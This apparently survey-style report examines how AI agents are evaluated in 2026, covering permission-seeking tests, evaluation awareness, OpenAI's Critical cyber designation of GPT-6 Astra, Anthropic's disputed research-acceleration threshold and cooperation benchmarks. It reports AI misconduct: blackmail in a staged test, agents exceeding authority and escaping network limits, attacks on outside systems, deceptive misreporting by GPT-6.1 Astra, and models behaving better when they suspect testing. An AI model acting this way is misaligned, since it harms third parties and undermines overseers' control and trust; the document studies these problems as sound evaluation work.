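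In the same ten scenarios, the model asked its operator for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. It always received a standard automatic reply telling it to proceed and use its best judgement, which keeps agents working when nobody is there to answer. It treated this reply as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after remarking that the message was probably automatic. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission. An evaluator could change the reply to state that nobody is available and that the agent has no new permissions. The test would then show whether an agent goes ahead only when the reply is vague or also when it clearly gives no permission.

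### The objection that scenarios are contrived

People had questioned such tests before AISI built this one. In 2025, Anthropic published a study of what it called agentic misalignment. Models working for a fictional company learned from its emails that an employee planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* recounts that most press coverage did not make clear that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had tried repeatedly.

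The lead author, Aengus Lynch, acknowledged that if the model proposed emailing the chief executive instead, the researchers added that he was on a plane. An agent with no other way to reach its goal will either give up or do something harmful, so its choice reveals little about how it would act with normal options. In July 2025, AISI researchers criticised tests of this kind for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions and inviting exaggerated interpretations. They compared the tests to studies in the 1970s in which researchers read too much into chimpanzees' use of sign language.

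Lynch replied that the purpose was to show people what the risks look like. This is a good defence of a demonstration, since one example is enough to show that a model can do something. But one example doesn't support claims about how likely the behaviour is, and some of the headlines implied such claims.

The July 2026 incidents weaken the objection further, because nobody at AISI was trying to elicit deception. The setting was still unusual, since the filters were off and some tasks were apparently impossible. But ordinary work also includes tasks that an agent cannot finish within its permissions, such as when a password has expired or a colleague is away. The later simulation meets several of AISI's criticisms from 2025. It tests several models on the same scenarios, counts failures as well as successes, and changes one sentence and nothing else. But it does not show how often such situations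 arise.

### When the agent suspects a test

Evaluation awareness can distort a measured propensity in either direction. If an agent thinks its surroundings are fake, it may attack because it believes nobody can get hurt, and the test then overestimates how often it would attack real people. An agent that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual, which leads to an underestimate.

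Järviniemi and colleagues looked for both suspicions in the models' written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the others. Astra was sometimes right, but in other cases it invented the evidence, as when it called a 64-character string fake because it had counted 63 characters. AISI cannot tell how much of Astra's higher attack rate comes from this suspicion.

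Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that its conduct might be under test, while newer Anthropic models considered this much more often. The fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to zero for Opus 5.5 could therefore mean that the newer model behaves better or that it recognises the test.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let w be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test of its conduct, a its rate of misconduct in those runs and u its rate in the others. Then

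observed rate = w·a + (1 − w)·u

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of all runs. It suspects a test in 90% of runs and never misbehaves in those runs. Its misbehavior rate when it doesn't suspect a test is then 1%/0.1, or 10%. If it suspected a test in every run, the results would contain no information about that rate.

In practice, evaluators don't know w. Mythos 5 mentioned a test of its conduct in 2% of runs, but when researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers included testing its conduct. The question may have prompted that suspicion, or the model may have already suspected a test without writing it down. Runs in which a model suspects a test may also differ from the rest, for example because the simulation was less convincing.

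Studies from 2025 had already found that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in about 55% of runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. This is a correlation, because the researchers did not control what the model stated. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to train OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. The training reduced the rate of covert actions in their tests from 13% to 0.4%, but it also made the model mention being tested more often. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers added such remarks to the model's reasoning and more common when they removed them, so awareness of being tested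 probably accounts for part of the improvement.

The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. Souly and colleagues gave the simulating model tools for details it often got wrong, and more chances to correct its mistakes. Replays from real transcripts keep some of the original run's realism, although AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of those results because it was too suspicious. Realism may also become harder to maintain. In an experiment published in April, an agent in one of AISI's sandboxes worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity, despite initial precautions.

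Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting misconduct as important evidence of a problem even when the model claims to be in a simulation. Their argument is strong because Mythos 5 made that claim about a real person. A model that behaves well only towards people it believes are real is safe only if it can recognise them. Good conduct from a model that suspects it is being tested is much weaker evidence, since it may be behaving well just for the test.

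### What zero events can show

Even without evaluation awareness, a clean record proves less than it seems to. If an agent misbehaves with probability p in each independent run, the chance of seeing no misconduct in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at the 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

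For 100 runs, p is 2.95%, so the true rate could still be about 3% even if no events occur. For larger n, the limit is close to 3/n. A company whose agents do 10,000 tasks a day would need a rate below 1 in 10,000 to expect fewer than one incident a day, and would need about 30,000 runs without an incident to support that claim.

These figures assume independent runs. If 100 runs consist of 20 scenarios repeated five times, and repeats of the same scenario always end the same way, there are only 20 independent observations and the limit rises to 14%. Real repeats usually vary more, so the limit is somewhere between 14% and the figure for 100 independent runs. Adding scenarios is therefore more informative than adding repeats.

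The five other models in AISI's July test took no unsanctioned actions, but they had only 44 runs between them. A model with nine clean runs could still take unsanctioned actions in up to 28% of runs, so these results give no reason to think the five models are safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, which took unsanctioned action in one of its 35 runs.

Large numbers of runs can also mislead. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cyber evaluation runs and, according to The Indian Express, found three cases in which models had broken into real organisations' systems, or about one in 47,000 runs. But the models got out through misconfigured test environments, and most runs may have offered no such opening. A measure of propensity should include only the runs that did. If there were only 1,000 of those, the rate would be 0.3%, about 140 times higher.

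To predict how often an agent will misbehave in ordinary use, an evaluator needs to know how often it misbehaves in tempting situations and how often those situations arise. In AISI's ten hardest scenarios, GPT-6 Astra went out of bounds 8% of the time when given explicit limits. If one task in 1,000 resembled those scenarios, an agent with the same rate would produce one incident in every 12,500 tasks from those situations alone. The 8% is a rough estimate from a simulation, and the one in 1,000 is invented. A better figure for how often such situations arise would have to come from records of the work people actually give to agents.

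## GPT-6 Astra and how a test result leads to restricted access

AI companies use evaluations to decide who may use a model and for what. OpenAI makes these decisions under its Preparedness Framework, a set of company rules first published in December 2023. The framework sets capability thresholds for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at the highest level, Critical, for cybersecurity.

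The definitions depend on two technical terms. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, and an exploit is a working method of attacking through a flaw. A model reaches High, the level below Critical, if it can write zero-day exploits that work remotely against well-defended systems. OpenAI also counts a model as High if it gives meaningful help with complex, stealthy break-ins at companies or industrial sites. A model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

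- It can find zero-days and write working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems and without human intervention.
- It can devise new attack strategies and carry them out from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a general goal.

Critical therefore requires more breadth and more independence than High.

### The August statement

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI based this judgement on a few days of internal tests and on experts' assessments. It had not shown that the model met either condition, but it paused all internal work with Astra that lacked stricter controls, such as isolated test environments and limits on network access. It also had monitors read the model's reasoning whenever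 Astra worked as an agent, including during training.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cited the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence on Astra as reasons for better monitoring and containment at every stage of training. After the incident, OpenAI had paused some frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks. OpenAI also held back a large training run for future versions until 28 August.

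Evaluators usually rule out an ability by showing that the model can't do an easier task, because failed attempts at the harder task are weak evidence on their own. If a model can't exploit a known flaw even with good tools and a large budget, it is unlikely to find and exploit an unknown one. Once the model can do the easier task, evaluators can no longer use this argument, even if nobody has seen the model do the harder one.

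*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several other institutions, sets out this way of thinking. It recommends that developers test whether a model has dangerous capabilities and, separately, whether it is inclined to use them. It also recommends treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that the model itself had harmful aims. The developer would then need strong evidence of safety before releasing it. Anthropic published its first framework of this kind a few months later, and OpenAI's followed that December.

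### What each kind of error costs

The case for acting on a mere possibility depends on how much each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, H the harm of wrongly releasing it and D the cost of wrongly restricting it. Releasing the model has an expected cost of pH, because the harm occurs only if the model is dangerous. Restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)D, because the restriction is a mistake only if the model is safe. Restriction is cheaper when

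pH > (1 − p)D

p > D/(D + H)

If wrongly releasing a model costs 99 times as much as wrongly restricting it, restriction costs less on average whenever the probability that the model is unsafe exceeds 1%. Suppose a wrong restriction costs $10 million, a wrong release costs $990 million, and the company is 95% sure that its model is safe. Releasing the model would then cost $49.5 million on average, compared with $9.5 million for restricting it.

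A clean test result may not be enough to bring p below 1%. Suppose evaluators start with a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and their test clears every safe model but also 10% of dangerous ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous is

(0.2 × 0.1)/(0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4%

The company should still restrict access to the model. The test would justify release only if it missed fewer than about 4% of dangerous models, and evaluators rarely know a test's miss rate that precisely.

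The formula holds only if restriction prevents all the harm. If it prevents only a share r, the condition becomes p > D/(D + rH). With r = 10% and H still 99 times D, p has to exceed about 9%. Restriction prevents less harm when attackers can soon get a similar ability elsewhere, for example from an open-weight model, so the case for it weakens as other developers catch up.

D is also easy to underestimate in cybersecurity, because defenders need the same skills to find flaws before attackers do. If keeping a model from defenders raises D to a ninth of H, restriction is worthwhile only when p exceeds 10%. Two people who agree on the test results can therefore disagree about release because they estimate H and D differently.

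### The evidence behind the designation

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen these flaws in training, OpenAI built an internal version of the test with 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra ran code of its choice far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and exploited two zero-days during the test.

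Tests that use known software flaws mainly show whether a model can write exploits. To find out whether Astra could also discover flaws, OpenAI had experts lead tests against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra built an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control of the system.

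These results are impressive, but they don't establish every part of the definition. The first condition requires success in "many" hardened systems, and the published examples cover only a few. It also rules out human intervention, but OpenAI says only that Astra works without a person guiding each step, and doesn't report how much the experts helped. The evidence for the second condition is even weaker, and Irregular reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its tests that month.

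OpenAI may have stronger results that it didn't publish, since details of working attacks could help criminals. But the published evidence supports "cannot rule out" much better than "meets the threshold". The difference matters little in practice for Astra, because inadequate safeguards could do far more harm than unnecessary ones, which justified strict safeguards either way. It would matter more if OpenAI wanted to treat a later model as less than Critical on similar evidence.

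### Who may use which functions

The designation didn't stop OpenAI from releasing Astra. Under the framework, the company also had to judge whether its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and it decided that they did. It then gave different users different access:

| Users | Access announced on 1 September |
|---|---|
| General users | Astra with refusals and filters against harmful cyber requests |
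| Accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk | The same, with broader refusals and monitoring that takes in more context |
| A small group of testers | Advanced cybersecurity work from the start |
| Members of Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive work | Advanced cybersecurity work at a later stage |

This arrangement reduces D, because most customers lose only functions they would rarely use. It also depends on OpenAI's ability to tell defenders from attackers.

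OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in these tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses filters outside the model and looks for patterns across an account's conversations.

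Other monitors look for unauthorised actions by the model itself. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these monitors may mistakenly interrupt legitimate tasks, including long ones unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may get a chance to review the flagged action. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops.

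False alarms can outnumber real ones even when a monitor is accurate. Suppose one task in 10,000 involves misuse, and a monitor catches 99% of those tasks but also flags 0.5% of legitimate ones. In a million tasks, it flags 99 cases of misuse and about 5,000 legitimate tasks, so 98% of its alarms are false. The interruptions to those legitimate tasks are part of D.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Four weeks after the designation, OpenAI shelved Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of how the model behaved. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than GPT-6 Astra in the company's own tests and, in some of them, gave an inaccurate account of what it had done.

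Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model also went beyond what users had authorised, sometimes carrying on without asking permission or using outside tools when this could be unsafe. It had also become less likely to leave tasks unfinished. Both changes could come from the same increase in persistence, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, acknowledged that the balance is hard to find. A test that rewarded only finished tasks would have made GPT-6.1 Astra look like a plain improvement.

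Jain explained that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work. This bar is much vaguer than the definition of Critical. Without a published pass mark, nobody outside the company can tell how far short it fell, or whether GPT-6 Astra would have met the same standard.

OpenAI's evidence for GPT-6 Astra's good conduct included results from honeypots, tempting targets planted to see whether a model attacks them. It built them from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the test at the centre of the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted targets in 56% of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. But Astra attacked outsiders in about three in ten of AISI's simulated runs. OpenAI had strengthened its safety training after the Hugging Face incident, so the honeypots may have tested Astra on the kind of misconduct it had just learned to avoid.

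OpenAI has also restricted work on its models inside the company. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes how, on 20 September, a different model got round its network limits during training and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. It then paused training, testing and tool use with its most capable models until it had better precautions. The framework requires safeguards for Critical models during development as well, because a ban on public release would not prevent incidents like this one.

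### Anthropic's disputed threshold

OpenAI declared that Astra had reached a threshold. Anthropic's dispute with METR was about a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which Anthropic said it had not reached. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes this threshold as the point where Anthropic's AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

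The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which covered the situation on 15 July, stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators.

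In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had too few respondents and coarse questions. For the new investigation, Anthropic gave METR access from 12 August to 29 October. METR's list of what it received, quoted in the AI newsletter thezvi, includes test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and about 15 interviews with staff.

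METR published its findings on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that METR also found that the public report understated the acceleration.

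METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how fast the company's models were improving by the autumn. Its main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

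Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that this is higher than the factor of 1.7 Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model because METR included newer, unreleased models. The estimate could still be too high, because the index favours tasks that are easy to check, or because progress before October 2025 was unusually slow. Employees' own estimates were much higher, at about 12 times their normal productivity, but METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. One person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

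Whether a factor of 1.9 crosses the threshold depends partly on whether the threshold counts only the speed-up caused by AI, as Rodriguez's description suggests. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with considerable uncertainty. 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would account for a factor of about 1.7. The same calculation gives 1.4 at the lower end of the confidence interval and 2.4 at the upper end. By that measure, the best estimate is below the threshold, but the interval extends well above it. METR's Ajeya Cotra nevertheless concluded from the report and Anthropic's rules that the company had crossed it.

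The disagreement is also about the standard of proof. OpenAI applied strict controls to Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model was Critical. Under that standard, Anthropic's private estimate would have been enough to treat the threshold as reached in July. Anthropic could reply that crossing an early-warning line is not itself a catastrophe, so H is smaller and acting on a best estimate is reasonable. But the precautions at stake, better security and closer monitoring, are also much less disruptive than halting a release. METR was right to want "roughly two" reported instead of "less than two", because readers of the public version couldn't tell how close the estimate was to two.

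Readers of METR's work face a similar problem. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up could help other companies go faster too. That is a real danger, but Anthropic decides what is too dangerous to publish and also has a commercial interest in keeping it secret.

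### What the EU Code of Practice asks of evaluations

One way round this problem under EU law is to show the evidence to a regulator. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. Signing it is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the Act.

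Signatories to the Code's safety and security chapter have to assess four risks: mass-casualty weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They define levels of risk in advance and add a safety margin for uncertainty. If Anthropic's threshold of two had a margin of 0.2, for instance, any estimate above 1.8 would trigger the precautions.

The Code calls for reproducible evaluations that are valid inside and outside the test. Evaluators must draw out a model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could, and reduce the risk that the model underperforms on purpose. They need enough time, computing power and access to the model, including, where appropriate, a version with few safeguards. A company that signs the Code must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find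 any.

The company reports the results to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The Office can see material that would be unsafe to publish, so an outside check is possible even when a company withholds details from the public. However, the Code leaves companies to define their own risk levels, so two signatories could run equally good tests, get the same result and impose different restrictions.

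### Companies as judges of their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote the thresholds they had to apply, chose most of the tests and decided whether the results crossed those thresholds. Both also earn money by releasing models. Critics therefore have good reason to doubt a company that finds its own model safe.

The best reply is that OpenAI acted against its immediate commercial interest with Astra. It delayed parts of the model's development, limited its most advanced functions and gave up the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Finding a model dangerous could still serve as advertising, but outside tests by AISI and Irregular support the claim that Astra was unusually capable. The worry applies more when a company finds its model safe, because the company keeps the profit while other people bear much of the risk.

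Voluntary slowdowns are harder to check. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay the start of training its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company had seen the original date. It grants that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The disclosure makes the delay more credible but doesn't show whether it was long enough.

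Outside evaluators help only as far as they are independent. METR runs on donations and takes no payment for assessing risks, but AI companies give it free tokens and access to models. A company could withdraw that access after an unwelcome report. METR criticized both Anthropic reports, which suggests that it doesn't simply approve what it reviews. The larger weakness is that companies choose whether to invite METR, so the public may never get an assessment of the company with the most to hide.

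Critics also accuse companies of moving their thresholds when a model gets close to reaching them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework gives these critics some grounds, because it lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to announce any adjustment and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause has a reasonable basis, because a restriction achieves less when attackers can use another company's model, but it also means the least careful developer can lead others to weaken their safeguards.

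Some changes to thresholds are reasonable, because nobody could predict in 2023 exactly what a dangerous model would look like. It matters whether a company makes the change before or after it sees the results. OpenAI defined Critical well before it tested Astra, and applied that definition. Anthropic had difficulty because its threshold didn't specify how sure the company had to be. A rule that triggered the precautions at, for example, a 10% chance of exceeding a factor of two would have left much less to argue about in August.

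## CooperBench and other tests of whether agents can work with a partner

Most of the tests so far measure what an agent does alone. An agent with a partner also has to find out what the partner is doing, explain what it needs and keep to what they agree. Researchers have built tests of these skills to find out what agents lack as teammates, not to decide whether to restrict the agents.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) names four capabilities that cooperation depends on and illustrates them with self-driving cars. Understanding means knowing what others believe, want and can do, such as whether a pedestrian looking at her phone has noticed the car. Communication includes reading a police officer's wave and warning the cars behind about debris. Commitment means making promises that others can rely on even when there is something to gain by breaking them.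 For example, a driver may let another car into her lane only if she can rely on it to keep moving across. Institutions are the norms and rules that help a population cooperate, from informal customs to congestion charges.

Dafoe and colleagues expected much research to cover cases where everyone wants the same result, and argued for also studying cases with mixed motives, where trust and deception matter. In most of the tests in this section, the agents want the same result. These tests reveal a lot about understanding and communication, but little about whether an agent would keep a promise it had reason to break.

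### Two features for one program

CooperBench gives two coding agents separate jobs in the same program. One of its tasks involves a function that groups items, such as users by city. The first agent has to add an option for treating "CA" and "ca" as different values, and the second has to add an option for listing the groups in reverse order. Neither job is hard, but both agents need to change the same few lines.

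*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) gives each agent its own copy of the code and shows it only the feature it has been assigned. The agents can message each other at any time but cannot see each other's files. When both have finished, a program merges their changes and runs the tests for both features, and the pair succeeds only if every test passes. Trivial differences such as indentation can block a merge, so the researchers first try an ordinary merge, then one that keeps both agents' versions wherever they conflict, and finally a small model trained to resolve such differences.

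The benchmark has 652 of these tasks from 12 open-source projects. For each group of features, the researchers wrote a joint solution that passes all the tests, which shows that the features are compatible.

In the comparison runs, a single agent builds both features. The model, starting code, tests and total amount of work stay the same. The pair can take more actions in total, because each agent may take up to 100. However, the single agent sees both descriptions, works in one copy of the code and never has to merge anything. The difference in results between the two conditions therefore includes the effect of splitting the information and the workspace, as well as any failure to communicate.

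| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each | Points lost | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) | 20 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) | 21 | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) | 22 | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) | 8 | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) | 2 | 27% |

Across all five models, successes fell from 1,039 to 558, a drop of 46%, but the paper's abstract gives an average drop of 30%. An appendix gives 41%, using a calculation that weights all difficulty levels about equally.

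The last two columns are useful for different purposes. GPT-5 and MiniMax-M2 lost nearly the same number of points, but MiniMax-M2 lost a much larger share of what it could do alone. The share is better for comparing how well models cooperate, because a weak model has few points to lose. The number of points is more useful for deciding whether to split a job between two agents.

### Why the pairs failed

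Khatua and colleagues also ran the pairs without messages, and final success hardly changed, with GPT-5 solving about 28% of the tasks either way. The researchers conclude that the agents fail to use communication to cooperate better, but the merging procedure accounts for part of this result. With only an ordinary merge, messages raised GPT-5's success from 14% to 20% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 12% to 17%. The advantage disappeared because the later merging steps resolved the conflicts of many pairs that hadn't talked. Messages therefore helped the stronger models avoid conflicts, but they took up to a fifth of the agents' steps, and software could do the same job without using those steps.

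Messages helped much less with what the code should do. In the grouping task, the two agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, nearly all about which lines each would edit. The new option should have been off by default, so that "CA" and "ca" would count as the same. The second agent reported that it was on, and the first agent didn't notice the mistake.

To find the causes, the researchers read 50 failed runs. They attributed 42% to wrong expectations, where one agent had explained its plan and the other carried on as if that code would not exist. Another 32% came from broken commitments and 26% from poor communication, such as leaving a direct question unanswered. With only 50 runs, the 95% confidence intervals are 29–56% for expectations and 16–40% for communication, so their order could change in a larger sample.

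These categories also don't include ordinary programming errors. A single GPT-5 agent failed 337 of the tasks, compared with 469 for the pair, so the pair probably would have failed many of its tasks even without cooperation problems.

Wrong expectations are failures of what Dafoe and colleagues call understanding. The broken commitments are less like their example of the two drivers, because an agent in CooperBench gains nothing by breaking a commitment. Typically, the agent says it has added code that turns out to be missing, and its partner had no way to check. If the agent pasted the new lines into its message, the partner could check the claim.

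Pairs that avoided conflicts tended to name exact files and line numbers. The conflict rate was 29% when an agent sent a plan in its first message and 52% otherwise. This is a correlation, but it held at seven of eight levels of difficulty, so easier tasks alone don't explain it.

In a small trial with 46 tasks, success fell as agents were added, from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. If each extra agent brought another feature to build, the extra work would cause some decline. Assuming agents succeed independently, a 69% success rate for a pair implies that each agent succeeds 83% of the time. At that rate, three agents would all succeed 57% of the time and four 47%, so the measured decline was steeper than the extra work would explain.

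### Mazes with half the map missing

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler task and a more informative comparison. Two agents must find a path through a maze on a six-by-six grid. Each has a map with about half the cells hidden, but together the two maps show the whole maze. The agents must agree on every move and have up to 50 turns. They can describe the maze in any way they like.

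A third model reads the conversation and extracts the agreed route. Because agents may count rows from the top or the bottom, a program checks the route under many conventions and uses the most favourable one. If the shortest route has a steps and the agents' last valid position is b steps from the goal, their score is

score = (a − b)/a

A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route gets 0.75. The score can be negative if the agents walk away from the goal, so an average of 0.75 doesn't mean they solved three quarters of the mazes.

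The researchers tested 32 models in three conditions. In the first, a single agent had the complete map. In the second, a single agent had both half-maps, and in the third, two copies of the same model had one half-map each. Half of the models were nearly perfect with the complete map. About a third did noticeably worse when they had to combine two half-maps, and nearly all did worse again with a partner. CooperBench has no equivalent of the second condition, which shows how much worse a model does when its information is in two pieces but it has no partner.

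One pair of Grok-3 agents failed because the first gave positions as row and column and the second read them as column and row. The mistake wasn't obvious because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in either order. Avoiding such mistakes requires what linguists call grounding, or checking that both sides understand a word or number the same way.

The result also depended on which model spoke first. When OpenAI's o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1-mini, the average score was 0.77 when o3 went first and 0.62 when it went second. In its opening message to a copy of itself, o3 defined a coordinate system, fixed the starting point and asked for the missing cells. When GPT-4.1-mini opened vaguely, o3 partly copied its style and planned only a move or two ahead.

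To test whether the opening itself mattered, Davidson and colleagues let o3 write the first message and then replaced o3 with a second copy of the weaker model. That message substantially improved the result, even though o3 had seen only half of the map and couldn't have described the whole route. When o3 joined later, it helped less the longer the weaker models had already been talking. An evaluator who always lets the same model start may therefore mistake the effect of a good opening for a difference in ability.

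### When the partner is a customer

τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service test that an idle agent could partly pass, gives the simulated customer tools too. In its telecom tasks, a customer may have no mobile data. The agent can look up the account and change the contract, but only the customer can see the phone's screen or turn off flight mode. To solve the problem, the agent has to ask the right questions and give instructions that the customer can follow.

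The designers also ran the tasks without a customer, giving the agent a description of the fault and control of both sets of tools. If the agent still fails, it probably could not work out the repair or apply the company's rules. If it succeeds alone but fails with the customer, the problem is more likely to be in the conversation. The models they tested did considerably worse with a customer than without one.

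The simulated customer can also make mistakes. If it misreads a clear instruction and presses the wrong button, the agent fails, and the comparison counts this as a communication problem. Evaluators need to read the transcripts to find out which side caused the failure.

Collaborative Gym (Shao et al., 2025) tests how well agents work with both simulated and real people. The person and the agent share a workspace, and either can act or send a message without waiting for a turn. Their tasks include planning a trip, analysing a table of data and writing the related-work section of a research paper. The evaluators assess both the finished product and how the two worked together.

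Agents working with people generally produced better results than agents working alone, but the comparison covered only the jobs that the teams finished. If a team finishes 70 of 100 jobs and does better on most of those, an employer still has no result for the other 30. Khatua and colleagues also point out that people in such tests can settle disputes, while the two agents in CooperBench have to do that themselves.

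### Calculating a cooperation gap

Subtraction gives the size of a cooperation gap, but the details matter. Suppose an agent attempts 100 customer-service tasks once alone and once with a customer, with these invented results:

| | Succeeds with the customer | Fails with the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds alone | 45 | 25 |
| Fails alone | 5 | 25 |

The agent succeeds on 70 tasks alone and 50 with the customer. If S is the success rate alone and J the joint success rate, the total shortfall splits into two parts:

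1 − J = (1 − S) + (S − J)

50% = 30% + 20%

The agent fails 30% of the tasks even without a customer, and its score drops another 20 points when it has to work with one. That drop is the cooperation gap. A developer who saw only the joint score of 50% might spend months improving how the agent talks to customers, even though more of the failures come from its reasoning.

The 25 tasks that the agent solved only when alone are not necessarily all failures of cooperation, because agents often get different results on the same task by chance. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) compared two set-ups before the coordination method in one of them became active. Of 100 tasks, each set-up solved 13 that the other failed, so 26 results differed although the totals were equal. The difference in totals is therefore a safer measure than the number of tasks solved only alone.

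The same invented table also gives the margin of error. With b tasks solved only alone, c solved only with the customer and n tasks overall, the standard error of the gap is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

With b = 25, c = 5 and n = 100, the standard error is 5.1 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 10 to 30 points. A test of this size could easily miss a gap of five points. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* found no detectable benefit from the coordination methods it compared, but its tests could also have missed a small one.

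A third condition, like the one in the maze study, can help separate the causes of the gap. Suppose a model scores 0.95 alone with the complete map, 0.85 alone with two half-maps and 0.55 with a partner. Combining the maps lowers its score by 0.10, and working with a partner lowers it by another 0.30. Without the middle condition, an evaluator would attribute the whole 0.40 to cooperation. A similar condition for CooperBench might give one agent both assignments and have it write each feature in a separate copy of the code, then merge the copies.

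### Whether 2026 models do better

CooperBench and the maze study tested models from 2025. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a 2026 model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 47 of the CooperBench tasks. A single agent solved 26 tasks, and an ordinary pair solved half as many, 13. The drop was about the same proportion as for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so better programming had not brought better teamwork.

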